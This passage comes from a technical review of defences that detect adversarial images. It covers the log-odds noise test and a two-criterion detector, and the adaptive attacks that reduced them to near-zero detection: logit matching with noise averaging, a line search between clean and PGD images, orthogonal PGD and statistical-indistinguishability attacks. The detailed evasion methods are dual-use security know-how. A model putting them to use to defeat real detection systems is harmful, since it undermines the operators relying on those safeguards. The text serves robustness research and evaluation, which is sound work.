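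Hu and colleagues cite two theoretical papers to support the premise that benign images are close to a boundary. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) derives upper limits on the robustness of any classifier, assuming that a smooth generative model produces the data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) gives a geometric argument that if the regions of all other classes cover at least half of a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point on the sphere lies within a short distance of them.

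Both results depend on how the data are distributed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites later work showing that adversarial examples are not inevitable if each class occupies a small enough region. The premise also depends on the classifier. In the published NeurIPS (2019) reviews, one reviewer asked whether closeness to the boundary holds for every kind of classifier. Adversarial training is an obvious problem case because it is meant to move the boundary away from benign images. Measurements on ordinary networks support the step count better than these theorems do.

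### The test on 1,000 ImageNet images

Hu and colleagues ran two attacks of up to 400 steps against a standard ResNet-101, using 1,000 ImageNet validation images, to show that the noise check alone is not enough. The first attack was optimised only to produce the wrong label, while the second also minimised the expected value of Δ.

Both attacks avoided making the classifier too confident. They took the classifier's probabilities for the clean image, swapped those of the true class and the target class, and used the result as the goal instead of a 100% probability of the target. If the clean image was classified as 87.6% cat and 11.8% dog, the goal was 87.6% dog and 11.8% cat. This is similar to logit mimicry, but it copies the confidence of one image rather than the average of a class.

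With the simple attack, Δ stayed far above the values for benign images, so the noise check could separate adversarial from benign images perfectly. With the noise-aware attack, Δ fell, started to overlap with the benign range after about 100 steps, and later dropped below it, which means the adversarial images had become more stable under noise than the benign ones.

The step count, K_t, showed the opposite pattern. Images from the simple attack needed as few steps as benign ones. For the noise-aware attack, K_t began to rise above the benign range at almost exactly the point where Δ stopped being useful, and after 400 steps the two ranges hardly overlapped. However, these ranges run only from the 30th to the 70th percentile, so they leave out 60% of the images, many of which may have had step counts typical of the other group.

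The noise-aware attack in this experiment wasn't designed to keep the step count low. The experiment shows that the other check catches an attack aimed only at the noise check, but it leaves open whether an attacker who accounts for both could pass both.

### The four-part attack loss

For that purpose Hu and colleagues designed an adaptive attack with one term for each thing the attacker needs:

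L = λ · L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4

Let t be the wrong class the attacker wants, CE(x, c) the cross-entropy loss of image x for class c, g_c the gradient of that loss at the adversarial image x′, and α the size of one step.

| Term | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L_1 | cross-entropy between the prediction for x′ and the swapped probabilities | make the classifier output t |
| L_2 | average of Δ over the noise | pass the noise check |
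| L_3 | average of CE(x′ − α · g_c, c) over the other classes c | let one step towards any other class succeed, so that K_t is small |
| L_4 | −CE(x′ + α · g_t, t) | let one step away from t change the label, so that K_u is small |

L_3 and L_4 must be indirect because the number of steps is a whole number and has no useful gradient. The attack simulates a single step of the detector's search and measures how close that step gets to another class. The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, large enough for nearly every attack to fool the classifier.

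L_3 and L_4 contain gradients, so minimising them exactly means differentiating a gradient. Hu and colleagues at first avoided this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a difficult part of the computation with a simpler one when calculating gradients. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that both terms are differentiable and asked for the exact version. It took 31 seconds per image instead of 14 and gave similar results in most settings. It was clearly stronger in one, the CW loss at the lowest learning rate, where detection at a 10% false positive rate dropped from 51.2% to 33.7%.

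### Detection rates and running time

The main ImageNet experiment used a perturbation limit of 0.1, which is more than three times the usual 8/255. Perturbations that large are often visible. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 20%. The learning rate sets the attack's step size. The table leaves out the K_u check because it caught almost none of the PGD images.

| Attack loss | Learning rate | Noise check alone | K_t check alone | All checks |
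|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |
| CW | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 68.8% |
| CW | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| CW | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 80.9% |

In the worst case, the detector caught 49% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at a rate of 10%. Feature squeezing caught less than 1% under comparable attacks, so Hu and colleagues' detector was a real improvement. But it is still of little practical use, because it misses about half of the attacks even when it rejects one in five benign images.

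The two middle columns show that with small steps the attack passed the K_t check fairly often but failed the noise check, and that the reverse happened with large steps. None of the six attacks did well on both checks.

Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The worst-case detection rate was 37.4% at a false positive rate of 20%, and 18.7% at 10%, just under twice what random flagging would achieve. Detection rates exceeded 98% in some settings, but only because the attack had failed to reduce Δ by much. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that CIFAR-10 violates both of their assumptions. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth of the noise that the ImageNet network did, and the images are relatively farther from the boundary because they have fewer pixels. Hu and colleagues advise against using the detector where the assumptions fail.

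On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.03 and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of CW images from attackers unaware of it. Feature squeezing caught 66.9% and 30.4%. When the limit was 0.1, the detector's rate for CW images fell to 57.0%, because a larger limit lets the CW loss push images far into the wrong class.

Checking a benign image took about five seconds on either dataset. At that speed, a service with a million images a day would need nearly 60 machines running continuously. On ImageNet, the noise check took 0.07 seconds, the K_t check 0.4 and the K_u check 4.5. The K_u check takes about 90% of the time but barely helped against targeted PGD. Hu and colleagues keep it because they found it crucial against untargeted attacks.

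### Do the two checks conflict?

Hu and colleagues go beyond these detection rates and claim that the criteria are "mutually exclusive" for an attacker, so that getting better at one makes the other worse. Their main evidence is a plot of the separate loss terms during the PGD attack on ImageNet, averaged over 1,000 images. L_1 falls steadily and levels off after about 50 steps. L_2 starts low because the attack begins from a benign image, rises while the image crosses into the wrong class, and then returns to its initial level. The attack fools the classifier and passes the noise check, but L_3 never gets low enough, so the image remains too many steps away from other classes.

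Geometry does not strictly force the two criteria to conflict, since benign images satisfy both. In the linear example, an adversarial image 0.5 past the boundary would match the benign one in the table on both checks. An attack has even more room to satisfy both on ImageNet. A standard ResNet-101 takes 150,528 input values, so if all weights have the same magnitude, an attack can cover a distance of 0.5 by changing each value by a third of a colour level. The detector's search may change each value by nearly eight levels, so it could reach a boundary more than 20 times as far away.

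The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that Ford and colleagues use, supports the same conclusion for curved boundaries. Given the share of noisy copies that a network gets wrong, the theorem sets a maximum, but no minimum, for the typical distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. An image can resist noise almost perfectly and still have an error right beside it if the region of errors is narrow enough.

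The attack itself may therefore cause the conflict in the loss curves. L_3 is stricter than the detector, because it requires the label to change after a single step, while the detector allows as many steps as a typical benign image needs. The four terms also compete, and λ is the only adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that L_1 would dominate and the other terms would have little effect on the final image.

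A supplementary experiment supports this suspicion. Hu and colleagues repeated the attack without L_3 and L_4, the terms meant to lower the step count. If those terms worked, removing them should have made the attack easier to detect. It did for PGD, but for the CW loss at the highest learning rate, detection at a 10% false positive rate fell from 60.1% to 30.4%. The four-part attack is therefore unlikely to be the best possible of its kind. Hu and colleagues suggested that it could be, based on the worst case over all settings, which was slightly better for the defender without the extra terms.

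At a reviewer's suggestion, they also tried an attack that needs no gradients. It treats the detector as a black box and searches until an image passes. It got past the noise check alone but made much less progress against the noise and step-count checks together. This is useful independent evidence that passing both checks is difficult, though such searches are generally less efficient than gradient attacks.

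A similar trade-off appears in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), which tests a score for how consistent a classifier's decisions are under small image changes. When the attack gave stability a weight of five, it rarely fooled the classifier and passed as stable at once. Only 6% of attacks at 4/255 and 9% at 8/255 still succeeded. That experiment likewise used one combined loss, and the paper doesn't claim robustness against stronger attacks. A loss that stops falling shows that one optimiser got stuck, but images that fool the classifier and evade detection may still exist. They did for the detector of Hu and colleagues, whose detection rate Tramèr and colleagues reduced to 0% on both datasets in 2020.

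## The re-evaluations of 2020

The log-odds test and the two-criterion detector had both still caught a fair share of the images when their designers tried adaptive attacks on them. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined both detectors, along with eleven other defences recently accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). They found stronger attacks on all thirteen using existing techniques. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the results.

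### Splitting the log-odds shift

Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious mistake in the published evaluation of the log-odds test, partly because it reports little besides detection rates. They therefore looked at what the statistic measures. The average shift towards class i is

E[z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η)] − [z_i(x) − z_y(x)]

Reversing the order of the logits in the second bracket changes the minus sign in front of it to a plus, so the shift is a sum of two terms:

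s1 = E[z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η)]

s2 = z_y(x) − z_i(x)

s1 is the average lead of class i over the predicted class when the detector adds noise, and it is usually negative. s2 is the predicted class's lead without noise, so it measures confidence and can't be negative. Neither is related to the standardised scores s_i(x) of the original test. The analysis leaves out the standardisation, which only changes where the thresholds lie.

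In the earlier cat example, the log-odds of dog against cat were −3.0 without noise and −0.5 with it. This gives s1 = −0.5 and s2 = 3.0, so the shift is 2.5. The benign cat picture also had s2 = 3.0, but its s1 was −2.5, so its shift was only 0.5. The next table adds the other invented images from that example and a CW image. The test flags any shift above 1.6.

| Image | s1 | s2 | Shift | Flagged |
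|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign cat | −2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | no |
| Suspicious cat | −0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | yes |
| CW, κ = 0 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 2.2 | yes |
| PGD | −10 | 20 | 10 | yes |
| PGD with EOT | −17 | 22 | 5 | yes |

The CW attack minimizes the change to the image, so it stops when the wrong class has almost no lead, and s2 is close to zero. The test flags the image because noise puts another class ahead on average, which makes s1 large. Tramèr and colleagues attribute the large s1 to the nearby boundary, but the boundary must also curve around the image, as it does for the images of Cao and Gong. Next to a flat boundary, s1 would average −0.01.

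PGD images fail because of s2. The wrong class still leads by 10 with noise, so in one sense the image is very stable, but it led by 20 without noise. EOT improves s1 from −10 to −17 but doesn't limit s2, which rises to 22, and the shift stays well above the threshold.

A high s2 makes an image more likely to fail the test because noise tends to remove part of the lead, and part of a very large lead is many logits. If noise removes a share r of the lead, the shift is r · s2, and the image passes only if r is below 1.6 / s2. An image with a lead of 3 can lose up to 53% of it, while an image with a lead of 22 can lose only 7%. The EOT image in the table loses 23%, not much more than the benign picture's 17%, and still fails by a wide margin.

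Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent against the log-odds test, since even a perfect optimiser would end at an image whose top class has an enormous lead over the others. A successful attack has to find an image that is at least as stable under noise as the average benign image, and on which the classifier is no more confident. In a linear classifier, both properties depend on the distance to the decision boundary, so an attacker who matched the confidence of a benign image would also match its stability.

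### Copying the logits of a benign image

The attack that follows from this analysis is logit matching. For each class t, the attacker picks any benign image x_t of that class and computes its logits. To make a picture of another class pass as t, the attacker runs PGD within the usual limit, but minimises

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the adversarial image's logits and those of a real image, x_t. Suppose x_t is a cat picture with logits of 8 for cat and 5 for dog. An adversarial image with logits of 14 and 3 has a loss of 6² + 2² = 40, and one with logits of 8.2 and 4.9 has a loss of 0.05. Cross-entropy with cat as the target would be lower for the image with logits of 14 and 3. The attack is very similar to the logit mimicry of *Are Odds Really Odd?*, but it matches the logits of one real image instead of a class average.

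Tramèr and colleagues tested logit matching on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255, using the code that Roth and colleagues had released and the wide ResNet on which they had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. The attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the adversarial images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten.

The 17% is surprisingly low, given that the loss doesn't involve noise. Logit matching keeps s2 normal but doesn't directly control s1. With a lead of 3, the test in the cat example would catch an image only if noise removed more than half of the lead, and most of the actual adversarial images evidently stayed below their thresholds. This suggests that much of the test's success against PGD came from excessive confidence, which magnified a fairly ordinary sensitivity to noise. It isn't proof, because matching the logits may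 also lead PGD to flatter regions.

To control s1 as well, Tramèr and colleagues added EOT, applied to the matching loss instead of the standard one. The attack then also minimises the average loss over noisy copies:

E‖z(x′ + η) − z(x_t)‖²

If z̄ is the average of the noisy logits, this can be expanded to

‖z̄ − z(x_t)‖² + E‖z(x′ + η) − z̄‖²

The first term pulls the average towards the target, and the second reduces the variation between noisy copies. The mimicry loss uses only averages, so it has no equivalent of the second term. Controlling the variation could also help against a detector that measures the spread of the noise responses, though Tramèr and colleagues did not test such a detector.

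With this change, the attack still fooled the classifier every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. The cat example shows how an adversarial image can look less suspicious to the detector than a benign one. A perfect match has s1 = −3 and s2 = 3, for a shift of zero. Benign cat pictures have an average shift of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the adversarial image scores (0 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about −0.7. A defender could also flag images that are too stable, but the attacker could then copy the noisy logits of x_t as well as the clean ones.

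Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that the attack, like logit mimicry, would probably fail on an adversarially trained classifier. They suggest putting s2 directly into the loss instead. That should be easier, since the attacker would need only a modest lead for the wrong class and nine shifts below their thresholds, rather than ten logits with prescribed values. They did not test this alternative attack or the detector on a robust classifier.

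### Why ten noise sources caught fewer images

A detector with ten kinds of noise caught fewer adversarial images than a detector with one. Tramèr and colleagues explain that every extra test gives benign images another chance to cause a false alarm, so the defender has to make each test less sensitive to keep the total false positive rate constant. They write that the detector "needs to lower the thresholds", but it flags shifts above a threshold, so a less sensitive test needs a higher one.

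For example, suppose one positive test out of ten is enough to flag an image, the tests are independent, and each has a false positive rate of 1%. Together they flag 9.6% of benign images. To keep the total at 1%, each test may flag only about 0.1%, which for normally distributed scores means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. An image that scores 2.7 on every test is then caught if only one test is used but missed if all ten are. An ordinary PGD image with a score of 16 is caught either way, so the higher thresholds mainly let through images that are only slightly unusual, as logit-matched ones probably are.

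This can happen even if only some of the sources are bad. Adversarial and benign images respond alike to noise of the wrong size. Testing with such noise adds false alarms but no useful detections, so the defender has to raise the thresholds of the good tests too.

The paper by Roth and colleagues describes a different rule, a majority vote, under which an adversarial image passes if it is unstable under only three of the ten kinds of noise. Extra tests can therefore override a correct detection, which could lower the detection rate even without higher thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues report only the combined result, so it's unclear how much each effect contributed. The defender had to run the network thousands of times per image and caught fewer attacks.

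### The four-part loss and the missing sign

The detector of Hu and colleagues is harder to attack with a single loss because it applies two tests. It accepts an image only if random noise hardly changes the class probabilities and a short gradient search can change the label. Tramèr and colleagues note that the second test would have stopped the earlier OptMargin attack, which made images stable under noise but did not keep their labels easy to change with a gradient search.

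Hu and colleagues tested the detector with a loss of four terms and one adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could reduce all four terms together. Even two terms are often hard to balance, and an attacker may have to keep adjusting the weight between them. Tramèr and colleagues also warned against relying on BPDA, the gradient approximation in Hu and colleagues' attack, which works only if the original computation is almost differentiable.

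Tramèr and colleagues noticed a discrepancy in the published results. At a perturbation limit of 0.1, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy loss and more than 32% of the time with the CW loss, though the two losses usually give results within a few percentage points of each other. This led them to read the code, and they found that its version of PGD had no sign operator.

| Version | One step |
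|---|---|
| Standard L∞ PGD | x + α · sign(∇L) |
| Hu and colleagues' code | x + α · ∇L |

When the step uses only the sign of the gradient, every pixel value moves by α, however small its gradient is. Without the sign, the length of the step depends on the size of the gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, with respect to the logit of class y is p_y − 1, which is nearly zero when the classifier is sure of y. With two classes, 1 − p_y is 0.12 when the logit of y leads by 2 and 0.000006 when it leads by 12. If the logits respond equally strongly to the pixels, the step is about 20,000 times shorter for the more confident image.

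Tramèr and colleagues give a similar range for real networks. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is often 0.00001 or less when the classifier is confident and can be as large as 1 when two classes are almost equally likely. The gradient of the CW loss, which uses logits, usually varies by no more than a factor of ten. This explains why the CW loss did so much better in the published experiments.

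Hu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left out the sign on purpose. The third and fourth terms of their loss fit this account, since both simulate a step along the plain gradient. The choice also affects the detector, which counts the steps in the same kind of search to estimate how far an image is from the boundary. But if two images are equally far from the boundary and the gradient at one is a hundred times smaller, that image needs roughly a hundred times as many steps.

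Tramèr and colleagues believe that the detector would probably have been more effective with the sign, but they did not test this. The sign could also have made it less effective, because without it the count partly measures confidence, and adversarial images are often classified with high confidence. This uncertainty didn't affect their attack, which targeted the detector as Hu and colleagues had built it.

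### A search along a straight line

To pass both checks, an adversarial image has to be far enough past the boundary to be stable under noise and close enough for a short search to get back across. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images directly, without a combined loss. They first ran 100 steps of standard PGD, with the sign, to get an adversarial image x′ that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. They then considered the mixtures of x′ and the original image x:

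x_α = α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

The mixture x_α is the original image at α = 0 and the adversarial image at α = 1. Since x_α − x = α · (x′ − x), every mixture is within the perturbation limit if x′ is.

Their first version tried 1,000 values of α and ran the detector on each mixture. This took several minutes per image, because each run of the detector includes a gradient search. It also sometimes missed a solution that a finer search would have found. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to suitable values of α being below 0.0001. That figure is strange if taken literally, because at a perturbation limit of 0.1, such a mixture changes no pixel value by more than about 0.003 of a colour level, and saving the image in an ordinary file would remove the change. They may have meant that the range of suitable values was less than 0.0001 wide.

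A binary search is faster. It starts with the range from 0 to 1, tests the midpoint, and keeps one half of the range, based on the definition of x_α. A stable image that needs too many steps is too deep in the wrong class and has to move back towards the original, so α has to shrink and the midpoint becomes the new upper end of the range. An unstable image that needs few steps is too close to the boundary, so α has to grow and the midpoint becomes the new lower end.

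The two assignments in the paper's printed update rules are swapped, probably through a writing error. The accompanying explanation correctly describes moving overly deep images closer to the boundary.

The linear example from the previous section shows the difference. The original image is 0.5 from the boundary on the correct side, and x′ is 3.0 past it, so x_α is 3.5α − 0.5 past it. As before, the noise has σ = 0.1, each gradient step covers 0.1, and the detector rejects an image if noise flips its label more than 1% of the time or if it needs more than ten steps.

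| Rule | α | Distance past the boundary | Flip probability | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 1.25 | practically zero | 13 | too deep |
| Derived from x_α | 0.25 | 0.375 | about 1 in 11,000 | 4 | accepted |
| As printed | 0.75 | 2.125 | practically zero | 22 | even deeper |

Any α between about 0.21 and 0.43 would pass, and the derived rule finds one on its second try. The printed rule would continue to 0.875 and approach x′, which needs 30 steps.

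The search also has to check the label, because the original image normally passes both tests too. If a mixture still has the correct label, α must increase. Fourteen halvings narrow the range to less than 0.0001, while an evenly spaced search would need more than 10,000 trials to be as precise. On a real network with a curved boundary, a mixture can fail both checks. When this happened, Tramèr and colleagues generated a new x′ and started again.

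The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and to less than 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the adversarial images on either dataset. These images stayed within the perturbation limits of the original paper. Against Hu and colleagues' own attacks, the detector had caught at least 37% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of 20%.

For nearly every image, an adversarial version that satisfied both criteria lay on a straight line between the original and an ordinary PGD image. This refutes the claim that the two criteria are mutually exclusive. The attack using the four-part loss had failed to find these images even though they were within its limits.

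The interpolation attack doesn't use the detector's gradients, and neither did the black-box search that Hu and colleagues had tried without much success. But the interpolation attack uses the classifier's gradients to find a good line and then searches for only one number, whereas a direct search has to deal with every pixel value. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether logit matching would also have worked against this detector.

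### Attackers who can only ask for labels

All these attacks require the classifier's weights, which many real attackers don't have. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences, including the log-odds test, against attackers who can submit images but see only the label or a message that the detector has flagged the image. These attackers also have some or all of the classifier's training images.

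The attack builds a substitute for the hidden network.

1. Submit the available training images to the defence and record the labels. Discard any image that the detector flags.
2. Train a small network on these images and labels.
3. Make a copy of each image, changing every pixel value by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the recorded label. Add the copies to the collection.
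4. Go back to step 1, and stop after four rounds of training.
5. Run standard white-box attacks on the substitute and submit the results to the defence.

Mahmood and colleagues set no separate limit on queries, but the procedure itself limits them. The collection of images doubles between rounds, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images submits up to 400,000 different images in four rounds. Starting with 1% of the training images reduces this to 4,000. The log-odds test evaluated each image 256 times, so the defender would have to run the network more than 100 million times to answer 400,000 queries.

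They ran six attack methods on the substitute, in targeted and untargeted versions. The most effective against an undefended network was the untargeted momentum iterative method (MIM), a relative of PGD in which each step partly continues in the direction of the previous ones. The journal version (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) gives the L∞ perturbation limits as 0.05 for CIFAR-10, or about 13 colour levels, and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

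An attack succeeded if the defence returned a wrong label without flagging the image. The next table gives the success rates of MIM on CIFAR-10, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training images available | Queries | Success without a defence | Success against the log-odds test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | yes | 20.7% | 10.3% |
| 25% | yes | 40.3% | 24.2% |
| 50% | yes | 57.4% | 38.9% |
| 75% | yes | 60.8% | 41.2% |
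| 100% | yes | 74.1% | 42.2% |
| 100% | no | 61.6% | 38.3% |

The test lowered the success rate by an average of 19.3 percentage points across the five attackers with queries. On CIFAR-10 it was one of only two defences that gained more than 25 points against any attack by the strongest of these attackers. Queries raised the success rate by 12.5 points on the undefended network, but by only 3.9 points against the log-odds test. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that this is because flagged images provide no labels, which leaves the attacker with less training data.

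The test was nearly useless on Fashion-MNIST, where the average gain was 2.3 points. An attacker with all the training images and queries succeeded 86.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when there was no defence. Without queries, the attacker's success rate against the test was 63.4%.

The gain on CIFAR-10 also came with a large drop in accuracy on clean images, from 92.8% to about 71.4%, so the detector must have flagged roughly 23% of the benign images that the classifier labelled correctly. The attack without queries gives the fairest estimate of the detection rate, because it uses the same adversarial images against every defence. About 38% of the images that fooled the undefended network no longer succeeded. A detection rate of 38% at a false positive rate of 23% is only moderately better than flagging images at random.

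These figures are far worse than the detection rates of 93.8% to 99.1% that Roth and colleagues reported for PGD on CIFAR-10, at false positive rates of at most 1.4%. This may be partly because Mahmood and colleagues rebuilt the test themselves and set its thresholds using PGD images with a perturbation limit of only 0.005, less than a sixth of the usual 8/255. Images perturbed so weakly are hard to distinguish from benign ones.

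The false positive rates in their calibration results also seem to be mislabeled. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 0.3% at a stated rate of 1% to 99.3% at a stated rate of 80%, but a detector that flags 80% of benign images can't accept more than 20% of them. The numbers make sense if the percentages are the share of adversarial calibration images that the detector misses. In that case, the detector would have a clean accuracy of 75.2% when catching 60% of those images, which again indicates a much weaker detector than the original. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy was about 79% at every setting, so changing the thresholds had practically no effect.

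With access to the model's weights, Tramèr and colleagues fooled the classifier on every image without being detected, at a perturbation limit of 8/255. The strongest attacker who could query the model but not see its weights succeeded on 42.2% of images, at a limit about 1.6 times as large. Keeping the weights secret therefore seems to help the defender, but only the white-box attack was designed to pass the log-odds test. The black-box attack ran ordinary methods on a substitute model that had no noise test.

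A black-box attacker who knew about the test could also try matching logits on the substitute, but this would work only if the substitute's logits behaved like those of the hidden network. Flagged images could also be useful, because they show which inputs the detector rejects. Mahmood and colleagues discarded them to keep the attack simple and left open whether using them would help.

They also excluded attacks that perturb an image through repeated queries without a substitute, arguing that even a little randomness in the defence makes such attacks perform poorly. Tramèr and colleagues consider these direct attacks much stronger in general than substitute attacks, and say that even those that see only labels can match gradient attacks if they run for long enough. They estimate that the best substitute attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, whatever the defence. The 42.2% fits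 that estimate, so it is better treated as a minimum for what an attacker without the weights could achieve than as a measure of the test's security.

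## Attacks and proofs that apply to detectors in general

Tramèr and colleagues built a separate attack for each defence they broke in 2020, and they argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An attack that works on many detectors with little change would still be useful, because designers could run it before they publish, and a success would suggest that the weakness isn't limited to one design. Two such attacks appeared in 2021 and 2022. In the same period, Tramèr proved a theorem that relates the robustness of any detector to that of a classifier, which lets researchers judge a detector's claims without attacking it.

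### Working on one goal at a time

An attacker who faces a detector needs a wrong label and a low detector score. The usual approach adds the two goals together and minimises

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

where L is the classification loss for the label the attacker wants, g is the detector's score, and λ is a fixed weight. The four-part loss of Hu and colleagues was a longer version of this.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) explains why such sums often fail. If λ is too large, the image looks more and more like a clean one to the detector but keeps its correct label. If λ is too small, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label keeps rising while the detector still flags the image. In both cases the attack uses its limited perturbation on a goal it has already reached, which the paper calls perturbation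 waste. The attacker doesn't know the right λ in advance, and in the worst case no single value works throughout the attack.

Their simpler remedy, selective gradient descent, drops λ. Each step follows the gradient of L if the classifier doesn't yet output the target class, and the gradient of g if it does. The attack therefore never pushes an image that is already classified as the target class deeper into that class just to lower L.

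Alternating like this can go round in circles if the two gradients conflict, since each step then undoes the one before. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflict. Write a for the gradient of L and b for the gradient of g. While the label still needs to change, the attack replaces a with

a − (a·b / b·b) b

which is the part of a perpendicular to b. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 1 directly against a lowers the classification loss by 1 but raises the detector's score by 0.8. The formula gives the direction (0.36, 0.48). A step of length 1 against that direction lowers the loss by only 0.6, but to a first approximation it leaves the detector's score alone. When the label is right for the attacker and the detector still objects, a and b swap roles. (The formula printed in the paper, read in the usual notation, subtracts the wrong projection and leaves a vector parallel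 to a. The accompanying text describes the perpendicular one.)

Bryniarski and colleagues broke four previously unbroken detectors. The one most similar to the noise tests is the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector. It runs two networks on each image, the ordinary classifier and a second one that first applies a wavelet transform, and flags the image if their predictions differ too much. Its designers assumed that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary, so that a small change in the boundary alters their labels but not those of benign images. Noise tests make much the same assumption, but they use random noise instead of a fixed transform.

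The detector's designers had reported that at most 9% of attacks succeeded at a perturbation limit of 0.01. Orthogonal PGD succeeded far more often, even though each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label.

| Perturbation limit | Attacks that succeed at a 5% false positive rate | Attacks that succeed at a 50% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.1% | 76.6% |
| 0.031 (about 8/255) | 100% | 98.4% |

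At the usual limit, a defender who rejected half of all benign images would still stop fewer than 2% of the attacks.

None of the four detectors adds random noise to the image, so this is only indirect evidence about noise tests. The method should also work against the log-odds test if the attacker averages the detector's gradient over noise draws, as in EOT. For the two-criterion detector, the attacker would need to replace the step count with a smooth substitute, as Hu and colleagues did in their own attack.

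The attack also isn't fully automatic. Against a detector that reads the activations of the network's dense layers, with a perturbation limit of 0.01, the orthogonal version succeeded 37% of the time and the selective version 83%. An attacker who tried only the orthogonal version, the more sophisticated of the two, would have overrated the defence. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage applying the attack blindly.

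### Imitating a whole population of images

Logit matching and logit mimicry make each adversarial image look normal on its own, but a set of such images can still look abnormal. *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022) tested an older attack that matches the features of a single benign image at one layer of the network. Detectors that examine 100 images together flagged more than 60% of the sets at most of the network's layers.

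Their own method, the statistical indistinguishability attack, makes 250 adversarial images at once and compares them with a "guide set" of benign images that have the labels the attacker wants. The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which needs a similarity k(u, v) between two images' features. Here k is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

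average k within the adversarial set + average k within the benign set − 2 · average k between the sets

If the two sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are about equal and the squared MMD is near zero. If instead every adversarial image has exactly the average benign features, the similarity within the adversarial set is 1. With a similarity of 0.4 within the benign set and 0.5 between the sets, the squared MMD is 1 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.4. The measure therefore penalises adversarial images that all match the benign average, which the logit detectors of 2019 did not detect.

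The attack uses PGD with a limit of 0.03 to minimise the classification loss plus γ times the MMD. Kaya and colleagues found that they had to match every layer. When they matched only the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, a detector at that layer failed, but detectors at earlier layers, up to the fourteenth, caught 80% to 100% of the sets. Matching all layers reduced the detection rate to between 0% and 3% at every layer, while 97% of the images still got the label the attacker wanted.

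This attack also combines its goals in a weighted sum, so its results depend on the weight. Kaya and colleagues measured the trade-off with SAMMD, a detector that applies a trained version of the MMD to sets of images. They used sets of 300.

| γ | Images with the target label | Sets flagged by SAMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 32 | 97% | 6% |
| 128 | 58% | 0.3% |

Even at γ = 32, SAMMD detected the attack 78% of the time when given 2,000 adversarial images, half of them for tuning. Few defenders will have a batch that large and know that its images are either all adversarial or all benign.

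Kaya and colleagues defeated five published detectors of adversarial examples, SAMMD and four that judge one image at a time. Of the five, only the log-odds test uses noise. Density and I-Defender measure how typical an image's features are in the second-to-last layer, and JTLA compares the image with its nearest benign neighbours at every layer. The next table gives each detector's false positive rate when it catches 95% of the adversarial images. Flagging images at random would give a false positive rate of 95%.

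| Detector | Ordinary PGD | Indistinguishability attack |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender | 34% | 92% |
| Log-odds test | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA | 83% | 90% |

The log-odds test did surprisingly badly against ordinary PGD, although Roth and colleagues had caught 99.1% of PGD images with it at a false positive rate of 0.2%. Kaya and colleagues used a different network and the smallest perturbation limit at which nearly all attacks succeed, which leaves less for a detector to find. JTLA was so weak to begin with that defeating it shows little.

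Against the indistinguishability attack, the log-odds test was still the best of the four, though useless in practice. Logit matching with noise averaging had reduced its detection rate to 0%. The difference makes sense because the general attack matches features without noise and does not optimize how they respond to it, so any gain in stability is a side effect. A general attack can thus expose a weak detector with little effort, but when it falls short, a tailored attack may still succeed.

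They also tried an adversarially trained classifier, which most earlier attacks on detectors had not been tested on. At a limit of 0.03, the attack changed the label as intended for 42% of images instead of nearly all. SAMMD flagged 37% of the sets of 300, compared with 100% for PGD. At a limit of 0.07, the attack succeeded on 82% of images and SAMMD flagged 46% of the sets. The robust classifier made it harder to produce wrong labels and somewhat harder to avoid detection, but it prevented neither.

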